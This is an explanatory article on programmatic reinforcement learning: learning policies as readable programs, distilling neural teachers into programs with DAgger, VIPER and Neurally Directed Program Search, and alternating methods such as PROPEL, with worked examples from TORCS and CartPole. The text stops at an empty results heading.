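# Program synthesis with reinforcement learning: learning policies as readable programs, and whether they are easier to verify

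## What is a programmatic policy, and why is it hard to learn?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing system, learns to act from rewards. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In most current methods, the policy is a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of numerical weights. A programmatic policy is instead a short program in a symbolic language. It may be a decision tree, a state machine, a formula or ordinary code. Programmatic reinforcement learning is the study of how to find such programs and what benefits they bring.

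The practice of fixing a grammar in advance and searching only the programs it permits comes from syntax-guided synthesis, a line of work on automatic programming. Control engineering supplied many of the building blocks, above all the PID controller, which has controlled machinery for decades. The present line of research dates largely from two 2018 papers. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues searched for programs that drive a simulated racing car. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* introduced VIPER, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a trained network.

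Advocates usually claim that a program is easier to prove safe than a network, that people can read and audit it, and that it generalises better to conditions not seen in training. These claims need testing, and at least the last is already disputed. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) revisited the standard generalisation experiments and found that, with simple changes to how they were trained, neural policies could often match the programs.

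### Learning from reward

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. In CartPole, a standard exercise, a pole is hinged on top of a cart on a track. The state consists of four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity). The agent can push the cart left or right, and it earns one point for every step the pole stays up.

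The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with a discount: a reward i steps ahead counts γ^i times its face value, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Chance may enter both the environment and the policy, so the quantity to maximise is the expected return,

R(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ],

where π is the policy and E the average over episodes. Often the agent sees only part of the state. Verma and colleagues therefore let a policy depend on the whole history of observations and actions up to the present moment.

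Neural policies, which output a probability for each action, commonly learn by a method called the policy gradient. In REINFORCE, one of the earliest versions, the agent plays an episode with its current weights and records its actions and the return. For each action it took, the algorithm computes the direction in which to shift the weights to raise that action's log-probability. It adds these directions up, multiplies the sum by the return, and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, actions that led to high returns become more likely and actions that led to low returns less so. The method relies on small changes in the weights producing small changes in the action probabilities, a condition that neural networks are designed to meet but most programs don't.

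### Searching for a program

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program that meets a specification. Suppose we want a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. The grammar, which defines the allowed expressions, might include x, y, 0, 1, sums of expressions, and conditionals of the form "if … ≤ … then … else …". The specification requires that the result equal x or y and be no smaller than either. A search can then try expressions from shortest to longest until it finds "if x ≤ y then y else x", which satisfies the specification for every pair of numbers.

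Nobody can write down a specification of that kind for driving well. Verma and colleagues kept the grammar and replaced the logical specification with a number to maximise, the expected return. NeurIPS's *Generating Programmatic Solutions*, a conference tutorial, describes the result as reinforcement learning recast as learning to write a program. The joint problem is to find

e* = arg max R(e), over all programs e that the sketch allows.

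A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small programming language whose grammar defines all the policies that can be written. For most tasks, that is far too many to search. The sketch in this formula narrows the grammar further, or supplies a partly written program with gaps for the learner to fill. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the sketch as compensation for the size of the search space. The learner must still find the program's structure and parameters. The structure is the program's discrete shape, which includes how many branches it has, what each one tests, and where the loops are. The parameters are the numbers in the program, such as thresholds and coefficients.

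### Four forms

A decision tree is the simplest form. In the usual version each internal node compares one feature of the state with a cutoff and each leaf stands for an action, as *MAVIPER* (2022) sets out. The test can also be a weighted sum of several features. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, report a policy for CartPole with a single test of this type:

```
if -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity - 6.6*angle - 2.3*angular_velocity > 0: push left
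else: push right
```

It scores 500, the maximum.

A state machine adds memory, in the shape of a current mode. Rajabpour and colleagues describe one for a car that must leave a parking space between two others. Its core is a shuffle between two modes:

```
mode 1 (forward, steer left):   if distance to front car <= 0.30, go to mode 2
mode 2 (backward, steer right): if the car behind is too close, go to mode 1
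```

Another mode straightens the car once it is clear. When the car is halfway between its neighbours, it should go forward in mode 1 and backward in mode 2. A decision tree that uses only the current distances cannot distinguish these situations.

A formula needs no branches at all. Verma and colleagues found this one for steering a racing car, where TrackPos is the car's position across the track:

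```
steer = 0.97*(0 - TrackPos) + 0.05*(sum of the last five values of 0 - TrackPos)
        + 49.98*(previous TrackPos - latest TrackPos)
```

Code with loops is the most expressive form. Its usual test bed is Karel the Robot, a grid world built for teaching programming, in which a robot moves, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, use a Karel language with five actions, five yes-or-no perceptions, conditionals, "while" loops and a "repeat" of up to 19 rounds. It admits, for example:

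```
while frontIsClear: move
turnLeft
```

Such a program also has memory, since what the robot does next depends on the line at which execution has arrived.

### A worked example: accelerating a racing car

The best-known programmatic policy controls the accelerator in TORCS, The Open Racing Car Simulator. Verma and colleagues gave their learner the histories of 29 sensors, and the program that it found on the track called Aalborg uses two of them. TrackPos is the distance from the centre line on a scale that *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2018) spells out: 0 on the line itself, with values beyond 1 or −1 once the car has left the track. RPM is the engine speed. The competition manual, *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (2013), lists it in revolutions per minute, but the program's numbers only make sense on a scale from 0 to 1, which is also the range that Verma and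 colleagues assume when they prove things about it. In slightly tidied notation the program is:

```
if |TrackPos| < 0.001: target = 0.44
else:                  target = 0.40
acceleration = 3.97*P + 0.01*I + 48.79*D
```

The last line is a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, which is designed to hold a measurement at a target. P is the present error, here the target minus the latest RPM reading, so the further the engine is below its target, the harder the program accelerates. I is the sum of recent errors, here the last five, and corrects a small shortfall that persists. D is the previous reading minus the latest one. It is negative when the engine speed is rising, so it counters rapid change. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a controller with the same three terms for TORCS. Because the target depends on TrackPos, the program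 amounts to two PID controllers with a switch between them.

If a car is exactly on the centre line with RPM steady at 0.40, the target is 0.44 and the error is 0.04. P contributes 3.97 × 0.04 = 0.159. The five errors sum to 0.20, so I contributes 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. D is 0 because RPM isn't changing. The output is 0.161, a mild push on the accelerator. If the car is off the line, the target falls to 0.40, which the engine already meets, so the output is 0. If the car is on the line but RPM has just risen from 0.39 to 0.40 in one step, D contributes 48.79 × (0.39 − 0.40), or about −0.49, which outweighs the other two terms. If the four earlier readings were all 0.39, the output is about −0.33, even though RPM is still below its target.

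This kind of arithmetic is not feasible for a network with layers of 600 units, such as the one Verma and colleagues trained on the same task. It also suggests that for most of a lap the program is probably a single PID controller with a target of 0.40. The higher target applies only within 0.001 of the centre line, a thousandth of the distance to the edge. On a track ten metres wide that is half a centimetre, and a racing car is rarely so close to the line. A quick reading can miss this. Verma's doctoral thesis, *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2021), summarises a close relative of this program as accelerating if the car is aligned with the track's axis and slowing down otherwise. The lap times roughly fit the single-controller reading. When Verma and colleagues forbade branches, the best program lapped the easier of their two tracks in 1:01.60, against 1:01.56 with branches allowed.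 On Aalborg, the harder track, it lost about six seconds in two minutes and forty, which could be due to the missing branch or to different constants.

A related program in the thesis has the same structure but different parameters: a band of 0.011, targets of 0.45 and 0.39, and coefficients of 3.54, 0.03 and 53.39. Verma prints another version that keeps the original band of 0.001 and targets of 0.44 and 0.40, changes the coefficients to 4.92, 0.89 and 49.79, and adds a constant of 1.96 in one branch and 1.78 in the other. The constants come from multiplying out the integral term: 0.89 × 5 × 0.44 is 1.96, and 0.89 × 5 × 0.40 is 1.78. The rest of that term is 0.89 times the sum of the five readings, which should be subtracted. The thesis adds it, apparently because of a misprint, so the printed formula would give the steady car on the centre line an output of about 3.9 instead of 0.38.

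The readable structure of the program came from people who knew how to control a car. Their sketch specified that a policy consists of PID controllers with conditions for switching between them, and that each condition compares weighted sensor readings with zero. Verma and colleagues acknowledge assuming that one already knows PID control will work and lacks only the settings and the switching rule. The learner chose the sensors, the number of branches and the constants, which is still a real achievement.

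### Why the search is hard

Policy gradient methods need a smooth path from one policy to a slightly better one, and program structure doesn't provide one because, for example, no program lies halfway between "and" and "or". Carvalho and colleagues note that gradient methods still work for some languages, which are differentiable, but that languages whose policies carry internal state, such as those with loops, are often full of discontinuities. Learning policies in these languages requires trying discrete alternatives.

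Small edits can have large effects. In its original form, the TORCS program tests for the centre line with two inequalities, 0.001 − TrackPos > 0 and 0.001 + TrackPos > 0. Replacing the "and" between them with "or" makes the condition true everywhere on the track, so the program always aims for 0.44. Swapping the two readings in the derivative term would be worse, since a rise of 0.01 in engine speed would add 0.49 to the output instead of subtracting it, and the term would amplify changes in speed instead of damping them. Edits that don't change the return at all are just as common. In DoorKey, one of the harder Karel tasks, the robot earns 0.5 for picking up a marker, which opens a second room, and another 0.5 for reaching a goal square inside. If a program already collects the marker, an edit that takes the robot only halfway to the goal doesn't increase the return. Carvalho and colleagues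 found that several search methods got stuck at exactly 0.5.

The number of possible programs also grows exponentially with their length. Without loops or conditions, Karel's five actions give 5⁹ sequences of nine steps, or nearly two million, and about 95 trillion sequences of twenty steps. Random sampling is unlikely to find a useful program in such a large space. Even a program too simple to solve many tasks, such as "if there is a marker here, pick it up and move", rarely comes up. With the probabilities that Carvalho and colleagues assign to their grammar's rules, and ignoring their limits on program size, the chance of drawing exactly this program is about 1 in 140,000.

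Numerical parameters multiply the work further. A Karel program has yes-or-no perceptions and hardly any numbers, but a controller like the one for TORCS needs thresholds, targets and coefficients before it can run. Even a good structure will crash the car if its coefficients are bad, so a search must tune each promising structure before judging it. Hu and colleagues point out that local search, which improves a program by repeated small edits, needs a separate numerical optimiser for this tuning.

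A search has to run each candidate program to evaluate it. In the experiments by Carvalho and colleagues, a hill-climbing search tests 250 variants of its current program from 16 starting positions each, so it takes 4,000 episodes to establish that none of them is better. They allowed each search up to a million program evaluations. In TORCS, scoring one candidate by its return takes a simulated lap. Hu and colleagues observe that local search wastes much of this experience because it keeps the score but discards the record of what happened at each step, which a policy gradient would have learned from.

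Verma and colleagues tested how much the search depends on the sketch and on having a trained network to imitate, giving it twelve hours per track. Without the sketch, it found no program that could finish the race on either track. With the sketch but no network, it found a program that lapped the easier track in 2:07, but none that could complete a lap of Aalborg. With both, it found programs that lapped the easier track in 1:02 and Aalborg in 2:39.

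## How is a trained neural network turned into a program?

Without a trained network to copy, the search for racing programs did badly. Much of the early work on programmatic policies therefore first trains a network by ordinary reinforcement learning, then searches for a program that behaves like it. The network is usually called the neural teacher, or oracle, and the copying is called distillation. Gradient methods solve the reinforcement learning problem, and the program search only has to fit examples of the network's behavior.

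### Why imitation is the easier target

The return is one number for a whole episode. If a program crashes the car at the fourth bend, its return is low, but that number doesn't reveal which of the hundreds of decisions before the crash was wrong. A teacher supplies an answer for every decision. Verma and colleagues define the distance between a program e and a neural teacher N as

d(e, N) = Σ ‖e(h) − N(h)‖, summed over all histories h in a set H,

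where a history is the record of sensor readings up to some moment, and e(h) and N(h) are the actions that the program and the teacher would choose at that moment. If the teacher would steer by 0.20 and the program by 0.15, the error is 0.05, whatever happens later in the lap. A small change to a coefficient usually makes a small change to the distance, which is rarely true of the return.

Imitation also requires less simulation, because measuring a program's distance from the network only requires evaluating the program on stored histories. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) uses this to run large searches. For each part of the current program, its algorithm tries every replacement of the right type up to a fixed depth. The search can still get stuck because program structure remains discrete.

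### Drift, and how DAgger corrects it

The simplest form of distillation is behaviour cloning, which records the teacher at work and fits a program to the recording. If the teacher always keeps the car near the middle of the road, the recording contains no examples of a car near the edge. A program that copies the teacher almost perfectly will still make small errors, and one of them will eventually carry the car into a position that the recording doesn't cover, where the program's next error is likely to be larger.

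*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula for how far a student's errors can compound when it imitates a teacher. Let ε be the probability that the student chooses a different action from the teacher in the states that the teacher visits, and let T be the number of steps in an episode. If errors had no after-effects, the student would make about Tε of them. The worst case is T²ε, because the chance of a first error somewhere in the episode is up to Tε and that error can cause mistakes in up to T further steps. In an episode of 1,000 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, the student would make about one mistake without after-effects and about a thousand in the worst case. Some problems do reach this order of growth, so a better proof can't remove the square.

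Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the teacher and store each state it visits, together with its action.
2. Fit a student to the stored pairs.
3. Run the student and store each state it visits, together with the action that the teacher would have taken there.
4. Fit a new student to everything stored so far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the student that performs best in validation.

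In step 3 the student drives and the teacher only labels. If the student veers towards the edge of the road, the dataset gains examples of how to come back. In an optional variant, the teacher drives part of the time in the early rounds, when the student is still so poor that it would mostly visit useless states.

Ross and colleagues tried this on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which karts can fall off a floating track, with a human expert as the teacher and a simple linear controller as the student. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more data, because the expert's laps were all much alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds, with one lap added per round, DAgger produced a controller that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned controller kept getting stuck against obstacles, because its teacher always jumped from a distance and its training data had no examples of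 standing right next to one. DAgger's controllers encountered those situations in later rounds and learned to get free.

DAgger also has a better theoretical guarantee if the teacher can recover quickly from the student's mistakes. Let u be the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's loss relative to the teacher is then at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states that the students visit. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and this bound grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake can be fatal, u may be as large as T, and the bound again grows in proportion to T².

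DAgger suits a neural teacher especially well because a network can easily label any number of states, while a human expert gets tired. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison, distilled ready-made networks into roughly 40,000 small policies. DAgger clearly beat behaviour cloning both on classic control tasks such as CartPole and on the simulated robots of the MuJoCo benchmark.

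### Neurally Directed Program Search

Neurally Directed Program Search, the algorithm that found the TORCS programs, applies the same idea to programs that fit a sketch. Verma and colleagues first train a network, the teacher, to race. The teacher then drives one lap, and its sensor readings and actions form the initial set of histories. The algorithm uses these histories to build a pool of programs that closely imitate the teacher, runs each one in the simulator, and starts from the one with the highest reward. The choice of starting program affects the outcome considerably.

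In each round, the current program drives a lap, and the algorithm adds the resulting histories to the set, labelled with the actions the teacher would have taken. Next it generates templates, which are programs with blanks for the numbers. To make one, it replaces the constants of the current program with unknowns, deletes some sub-expressions, and grows new ones from the sketch's grammar, shorter ones first. It then fills in the numbers by Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the distance depends on the parameters and uses it to pick the next values to try. The candidate closest to the teacher becomes the new program and drives a lap to measure its reward. The algorithm stops as soon as a round brings no improvement and returns the program from the round before.

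The search is therefore guided by a program's distance from the teacher but stops based on reward, because the aim is a program that drives well and copying the teacher is only a means to that. A single bad round ends the search, even if a later one would have done better.

Verma and colleagues removed components one at a time to see which ones matter. The table gives the average lap time in a three-lap race on each training track. "None" means the search produced no program that could finish.

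| Version | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Full algorithm | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| No branches allowed | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| No teacher | 2:07.09 | none |
| No states from the program's own laps | none | none |
| No sketch | none | none |

On the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, fitting a program only to the teacher's own laps worked worse than searching without a teacher. The search without a teacher at least found a slow program, because it judged candidates by how they drove. A program fitted only to the teacher's laps had no examples of what to do once it left the teacher's racing line. This is one experiment in one simulator, but the result agrees with what happened to the kart.

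Verma and colleagues treat lap times within a second of each other as equivalent, since starting positions alone can cause such differences. When two programs' lap times are that close, their algorithm keeps the program with fewer branches. On CG-Speedway-1, it would therefore keep the branchless program, which was practically as fast. But the acceleration program they print for this track does branch, perhaps because the main search never found the simpler one.

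The method did less well on three classic control tasks. In the version of CartPole that ends after 200 steps, an average score of 195 counts as solved. The teacher scored 197.53 and the program 143.21. Bayesian optimisation works poorly when there are only two or three possible actions, because small changes to a parameter often leave every action the same. Verma and colleagues also tried an SMT solver, a tool that finds values that make a logical formula with arithmetic true or shows that there are none. They used it to find parameters that made the program match the teacher's action on as many histories as possible. This raised the CartPole score to 183.15, still below 195. On MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the solver's program scored −108.06, just above the threshold of −110, while the teacher scored −84.73.

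One of their CartPole programs compares the sum of recent cart positions with the pole's latest angular velocity and pushes left or right accordingly. It never reads the pole's angle. The one-line CartPole policy of Hu and colleagues weighs all four readings and gets a perfect score, so the search missed a good short program for this task.

### Weighting mistakes by what they cost

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher as one error. But in Pong the paddle's next move matters a great deal when the ball is about to arrive and hardly at all when it is on the far side of the screen. A decision tree of limited size should spend its nodes on the moments that matter. VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, achieves this with information that a human teacher could hardly provide. Many reinforcement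 learning methods compute a Q-function as they go. Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the teacher from then on, and V(s) is the return from following the teacher straight away. VIPER gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum over all actions a,

which is the most that a single wrong action could cost there.

The rest of VIPER is DAgger with one extra step. Before each fit, VIPER draws a new sample from the stored pairs with probabilities proportional to their weights, so a critical state may appear many times and a harmless one may not appear at all. CART, a standard algorithm that grows a tree one cutoff at a time, then fits a tree to the sample. Because the weights affect only the sampling, CART needs no modification. For teachers without a Q-function, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the teacher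 gives to each action, so an action that the teacher almost never takes counts as a very bad choice.

Counting how often a student disagrees with its teacher can be misleading. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with nine cells on either side. A door eight steps to the left leads down to a prize of 30, and the cell at the right-hand end holds a prize of 29.5. The teacher walks left and takes the door. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher in every cell but one, but it walks past the door and earns nothing. A student that always goes right disagrees with the teacher at every step until it reaches the end, where it earns 29.5. Counting errors therefore favours the student that earns nothing. Adding up the reward lost through each error favours the other student, because after most steps to the right the teacher could still turn round and reach the door in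 time, so those steps lose nothing.

VIPER's weight is cruder than this because it is based on the worst possible action. In the corridor, trying an unavailable move, such as going down where there is no door, ends the episode with no reward. The worst action loses the full 30 in every cell where either student errs, so all those cells get the same weight. The student that always goes left would again do better on a weighted count. The weighting only helps where states differ in how bad the worst action is, as they do in Pong.

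The guarantees differ in the same way. DAgger's bound on the lost return is uTε, where u is the largest loss a single error can cause in any state, T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate. For the weighted version, Bastani and colleagues prove a bound of T times the weighted loss, which weights each error by the loss from the worst action in that state. Both bounds also include a small extra term. Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps, a wrong action loses 200 points in a few critical states and one point elsewhere, and a tree errs 2% of the time but never in a critical state. DAgger's bound is 200 × 200 × 0.02 = 800 points, which is more than the whole episode is worth if each step earns one point. The weighted bound is 200 × 0.02 = 4 points.

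Neither bound strictly applies to VIPER's trees. The proofs require a learner with a convex loss, where any local minimum is also a global minimum, and tree growing doesn't meet that requirement. Bastani and colleagues describe this part of VIPER as a heuristic.

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distils networks into ordered lists of if-then rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, and measures how loose a bound based on counting errors can be. If no reward exceeds 1 in size and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the standard bound on the lost return is 20,000 times the disagreement rate. For a program that disagrees with its teacher 1% of the time, the bound is 200, which is the largest possible gap between any two policies, so the bound is useless. Garrido-Merchán replaced the count with the return actually lost through each disagreement, weighted by how often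 the teacher visits the state. On a key-and-door task with 16,944 reachable states, small enough to calculate everything exactly, this tightened the bound by a median factor of about 13,700.

Weighting makes trees much smaller. Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on a version of Atari Pong that supplies the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as numbers. The teacher, a network that plays from the screen image, wins every game 21 to 0. VIPER matched it with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459, so VIPER's tree had to grow sixfold to gain the last point. Larger trees also take longer to verify.

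Harder control tasks need bigger trees. For half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner from MuJoCo, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes that earned a return of 4,014, or 96% of the teacher network's 4,189. But a binary tree of that size has 4,879 leaves, each with its own action, which is too many for anyone to realistically read through.

### The representation gap

Some of what a teacher does may be impossible to express in the chosen language, and the resulting loss in performance is called the representation gap. In TORCS, the best programs lapped 13% slower than the teacher on CG-Speedway-1 and 45% slower on Aalborg. Verma and colleagues also found that the programs' steering varied only about a quarter as much as the teacher's. A PID controller probably can't reproduce steering that varies so much, though a limited search may account for some of the lost time.

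The weighted sum in the one-line CartPole policy draws a slanted boundary through four-dimensional space. A decision tree whose rules compare one reading at a time with a cutoff can only approximate that boundary with a staircase. Garrido-Merchán proves that if each reading has B possible cutoffs, the tree's disagreement with the network shrinks in proportion to 1/B, but the number of rules needed grows at least in proportion to B^(d−1), where d is the number of readings. In CartPole d is 4, so halving the disagreement takes about eight times as many rules. A language with weighted sums needs only one line, so the gap depends on both the language and the task and doesn't show that programs in general are too weak.

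The choice of language can also help the program. Garrido-Merchán's Prolog rules refer to objects and directions instead of coordinates. On a grid world in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door, nine of these rules were enough to track the teacher's return, even on grids of other sizes. On CartPole, which has no objects to refer to, the same method scored below VIPER in all fifteen training runs.

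Recent comparisons by Hu and colleagues give a sense of the total loss. They ran VIPER with teachers trained by PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. On CartPole the trees matched the network. On LunarLander, where a spacecraft must touch down gently, the trees scored 164.33 against the network's 283.11, and on a DoorKey task they scored 0.55 against 0.97. Hu and colleagues call this a distillation gap, a broader term that also covers losses from the imitation itself. Their own method, which trains a program directly on reward, reached 0.95 on DoorKey, so a program can come close to the network on this task, although their programs are written in a different language from VIPER's trees.

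Kohler and colleagues found similar results over more tasks. Their students were linear formulas, decision trees, trees with weighted tests and very small neural networks. On classic control, the students almost always matched their teachers. On MuJoCo, and on Atari games that supply the positions of objects instead of pixels, even students trained with the best imitation method did worse than their teachers on average. Some small policies solved Pong and HalfCheetah, but none solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 numbers in its state. Small networks tended to do best on classic control and trees on Atari, so no type of policy was best everywhere.

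These averages understate how well a careful user would do, because they include deliberately tiny students, such as networks with two layers of two units. The largest trees were also far smaller than VIPER's tree for half-cheetah. Some of the students were networks, so part of the shortfall comes from small size rather than symbolic form. By contrast, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that its tree programs, which use weighted tests, match their teachers.

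Closer copying doesn't always pay. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* describes a search for a program that swings a pendulum upright and balances it, with a small network as the teacher. After four rounds it had this formula, where θ is the angle from upright and ω the angular velocity:

```
torque = sin(θ) * cos(exp(sign(ω - 1 + exp(cos(θ))^2)))
```

This formula is simpler than it looks, because the sign function returns 1 or −1, which makes the outer cosine either −0.91 or 0.93. The formula is a controller with two branches. It applies −0.91·sin(θ) or 0.93·sin(θ) depending on one test, and it both swings the pendulum up and balances it. By round 56 the search had found a 121-token program that resembled the network much more closely but performed only slightly better.

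### Inheriting the teacher's failures

A student that imitates perfectly also copies its teacher's errors. DAgger makes this harder to avoid because it collects labels in states that the teacher seldom visits and was trained on least. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* notes that the extra states are therefore not always a clear benefit.

Bastani and colleagues wanted a decision tree for CartPole that provably brings the pole back to rest, a property called stability. They first distilled the tree from a neural network with a perfect score, but the score only required the pole to stay above a certain height. Neither the network nor the tree was stable. They then replaced the network with a controller from classical control theory that was designed to be stable, and the new tree was stable near the upright position.

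Distillation can also introduce failures that the original network didn't have. In a simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues found that their decision tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen, although the network caught the same ball. Both policies had perfect scores in testing, so the tests had not revealed the difference.

Training a program to imitate a neural network can be a mistake even when the network's policy is flawless. *SPOT* (2025), which presents a method for optimising decision trees directly, argues that the best policy in a restricted language may behave quite differently from the best policy overall. For example, a network might drive a car through a bend at the limit of grip by making many fast corrections. A simple program that tries to copy this line may slide off the track, when it could have stayed on by taking the bend more slowly. Imitation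 still pushes the program towards the fast line, because the distance between the program's behaviour and the network's doesn't measure what the program is able to do.

The copied program can then be improved using the reward. After imitation, Garrido-Merchán edits the Prolog rules one change at a time and keeps a change only if the exact return goes up. On the task with 16,944 states, the edited programs reached the best possible return in every run. When the teacher's training had been cut short, the programs beat the teacher in all fifteen runs. This method requires calculating the return exactly, which is feasible for a small grid world but not for a racing simulator.

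## How can neural training and program synthesis take turns?

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a neural teacher without regard for the language the student program will be written in. Alternating methods train the teacher for a while, fit a program to it, and then train the teacher again while pulling it towards that program. This makes the teacher more likely to learn behaviour that the next program can copy.

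Bhupatiraju, Agrawal and Singh (2018) describe an early loop of this kind in *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis*. It has four steps: extract a program from a network, repair the program, train a network to imitate the repaired version, and improve that network by policy gradient. They tried the later steps on CartPole, where the maximum score was 200. They began with a decision tree that scored 9.28 and edited it by hand to move the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. This raised the score to 104, and further edits raised it to 200. Networks trained to imitate the three trees scored 10.64, 66 and 185. After brief policy gradient training, they scored 38.65, 79.03 and 176.8.

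A good program therefore gives a network a head start. But most of the improvement came from the hand edits, and the best network still did worse than the tree it had imitated. The cycle also doesn't keep the network's behaviour close to the program's during the last step, so the network can drift back to behaviour that the language can't express.

### PROPEL

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PROPEL, which adds a network to the program instead of replacing it. The mixed policy is

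h(s) = π(s) + λ·f(s),

where s is the state, π the program, f the network and λ a small number between 0 and 1. If the program would steer by 0.15, the network outputs 0.50 and λ is 0.1, the car steers by 0.20. The network only supplies a correction, and λ limits how large the correction can be. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with a program, such as a simple hand-written controller.
2. Add a network with random weights. Hold the program fixed and adjust the weights by policy gradient so that the mixed policy h earns more reward.
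3. Use h as the teacher and fit a new program to it with DAgger.
4. Discard the network, keep the new program, and go back to step 2.

PROPEL can also start with a trained network and fit the first program to it. Stopping there would amount to one-shot distillation, as in VIPER or Neurally Directed Program Search.

Each round begins with a new network, so the program has to carry forward what the last network learned, and anything the language can't express is lost. Verma and colleagues do keep the states from earlier rounds, because the current policy h can relabel them without any new driving. Rajabpour and colleagues similarly say that PROPEL differs from one-shot distillation because it trains its network to stay close to what a program can express.

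Mixing the program with the network also makes neural training steadier. In his thesis, Verma writes the mixed policy as a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the program when the network is unreliable. In TORCS, intermediate weights worked well, but adjusting the weight automatically during training worked best. The resulting policy beat both the program alone and the network alone, and its results varied less between runs than the network's. Because the mixed policy still contains a network, these results show that PROPEL has a better teacher to copy, but not that its programs are better.

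### Mirror descent in plain words

Imagine every possible policy as a point in a very large space, in which the programs of a given language occupy a small part. There may be no smooth path from one program to the next. But from any program it is possible to take a small step into the surrounding space, in the direction that reduces the cost most quickly. The step usually ends at a policy that no program can express, so the algorithm then returns to the nearest program. Verma and colleagues call this "lift-and-project". If J(π) is the expected total cost of a policy (the return with its sign reversed) and η is the step size, the two moves are

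h = π − η·∇J(π), followed by new π = the program π′ that minimises ‖π′ − h‖².

With this squared distance, the method is projected gradient descent. Mirror descent generalizes it to other measures of distance, including some better suited to comparing probabilities.

Taking turns can produce a better program than copying a finished network. For example, suppose a very limited language allows a car only one throttle setting for the whole track. The ideal throttle is 0 in bends and 1 on straights, and errors in bends count nine times as much. If b is the throttle in bends and s the throttle on straights, the loss is 9b² + (1 − s)². A freely trained network reaches b = 0 and s = 1, with a loss of 0. The program closest to that network has a throttle of 0.5 everywhere and a loss of 2.5, while the best program has a throttle of 0.1 and a loss of 0.9.

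If we now start from the program with 0.5 and use a step size of 0.05, the gradient step moves the throttle to 0.05 in bends and 0.55 on straights, and the nearest single setting is their average, 0.30. The next two rounds give 0.20 and 0.15, so each round covers half the remaining distance to 0.1. The method works because the step is much larger in bends, where errors do more harm, and averaging preserves part of that difference. A finished network no longer contains this information, because it makes no errors in either place.

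PROPEL only approximates this procedure. It can't compute the gradient over the whole space of policies, so it uses the gradient of the network's weights, and it usually takes many small gradient steps before each time it converts the policy back into a program.

### What the theory guarantees

Verma and colleagues prove a bound on the regret, which is how much worse PROPEL's programs are on average than the best program in the language, π*:

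E[ average of J(π₁), …, J(π_T) ] − J(π*) = O( σ·√(1/T + ε) + β ).

T is the number of rounds. The gradient is estimated from sampled driving; σ measures how much that estimate varies by chance, and β bounds its systematic error, or bias. The projection error ε bounds the distance between the program the search finds and the truly nearest one. The O omits constants that don't depend on these quantities.

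With no bias and a perfect projection, four times as many rounds would halve the bound, but extra rounds soon stop helping if the projection is imperfect. If ε is 0.01, the square root is 0.14 after 100 rounds and can never fall below 0.10. Projection errors don't accumulate from round to round, though they do in some similar analyses. The bound is relative to the best program, not the best network, so it doesn't limit the representation gap. It also applies to the average over all rounds, whereas PROPEL returns the program from the last round.

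Several of the proof's assumptions fail in practice. The proof requires the cost to be convex, meaning that averaging the actions of two policies never costs more than the average of their costs. Driving can violate this. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average drives into it. The set of programs must also be convex, but the average of two short programs usually isn't a short program. Verma and colleagues point out that random mixtures of programs would solve this second problem, but PROPEL doesn't return a mixture, which would be harder to read than a single program.

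The projection is another weak point. A search over program structures can miss the nearest program by a wide margin, and ε generally can't be measured without knowing the nearest program. In the worst case, the noise σ also grows exponentially with task length.

For the version with λ, Verma and colleagues derive a bound of order λσ·√(1/T + ε) + λ²L², where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. This supports the idea that a small λ reduces the effect of noise. But with fixed constants, the formula can't hold for arbitrarily small λ. At λ = 0 it would give zero regret, even though the network would then have no influence and nothing would drive the program to improve. The theory helps explain why PROPEL is built as it is, but doesn't guarantee good racing programs.

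### Results on the race track

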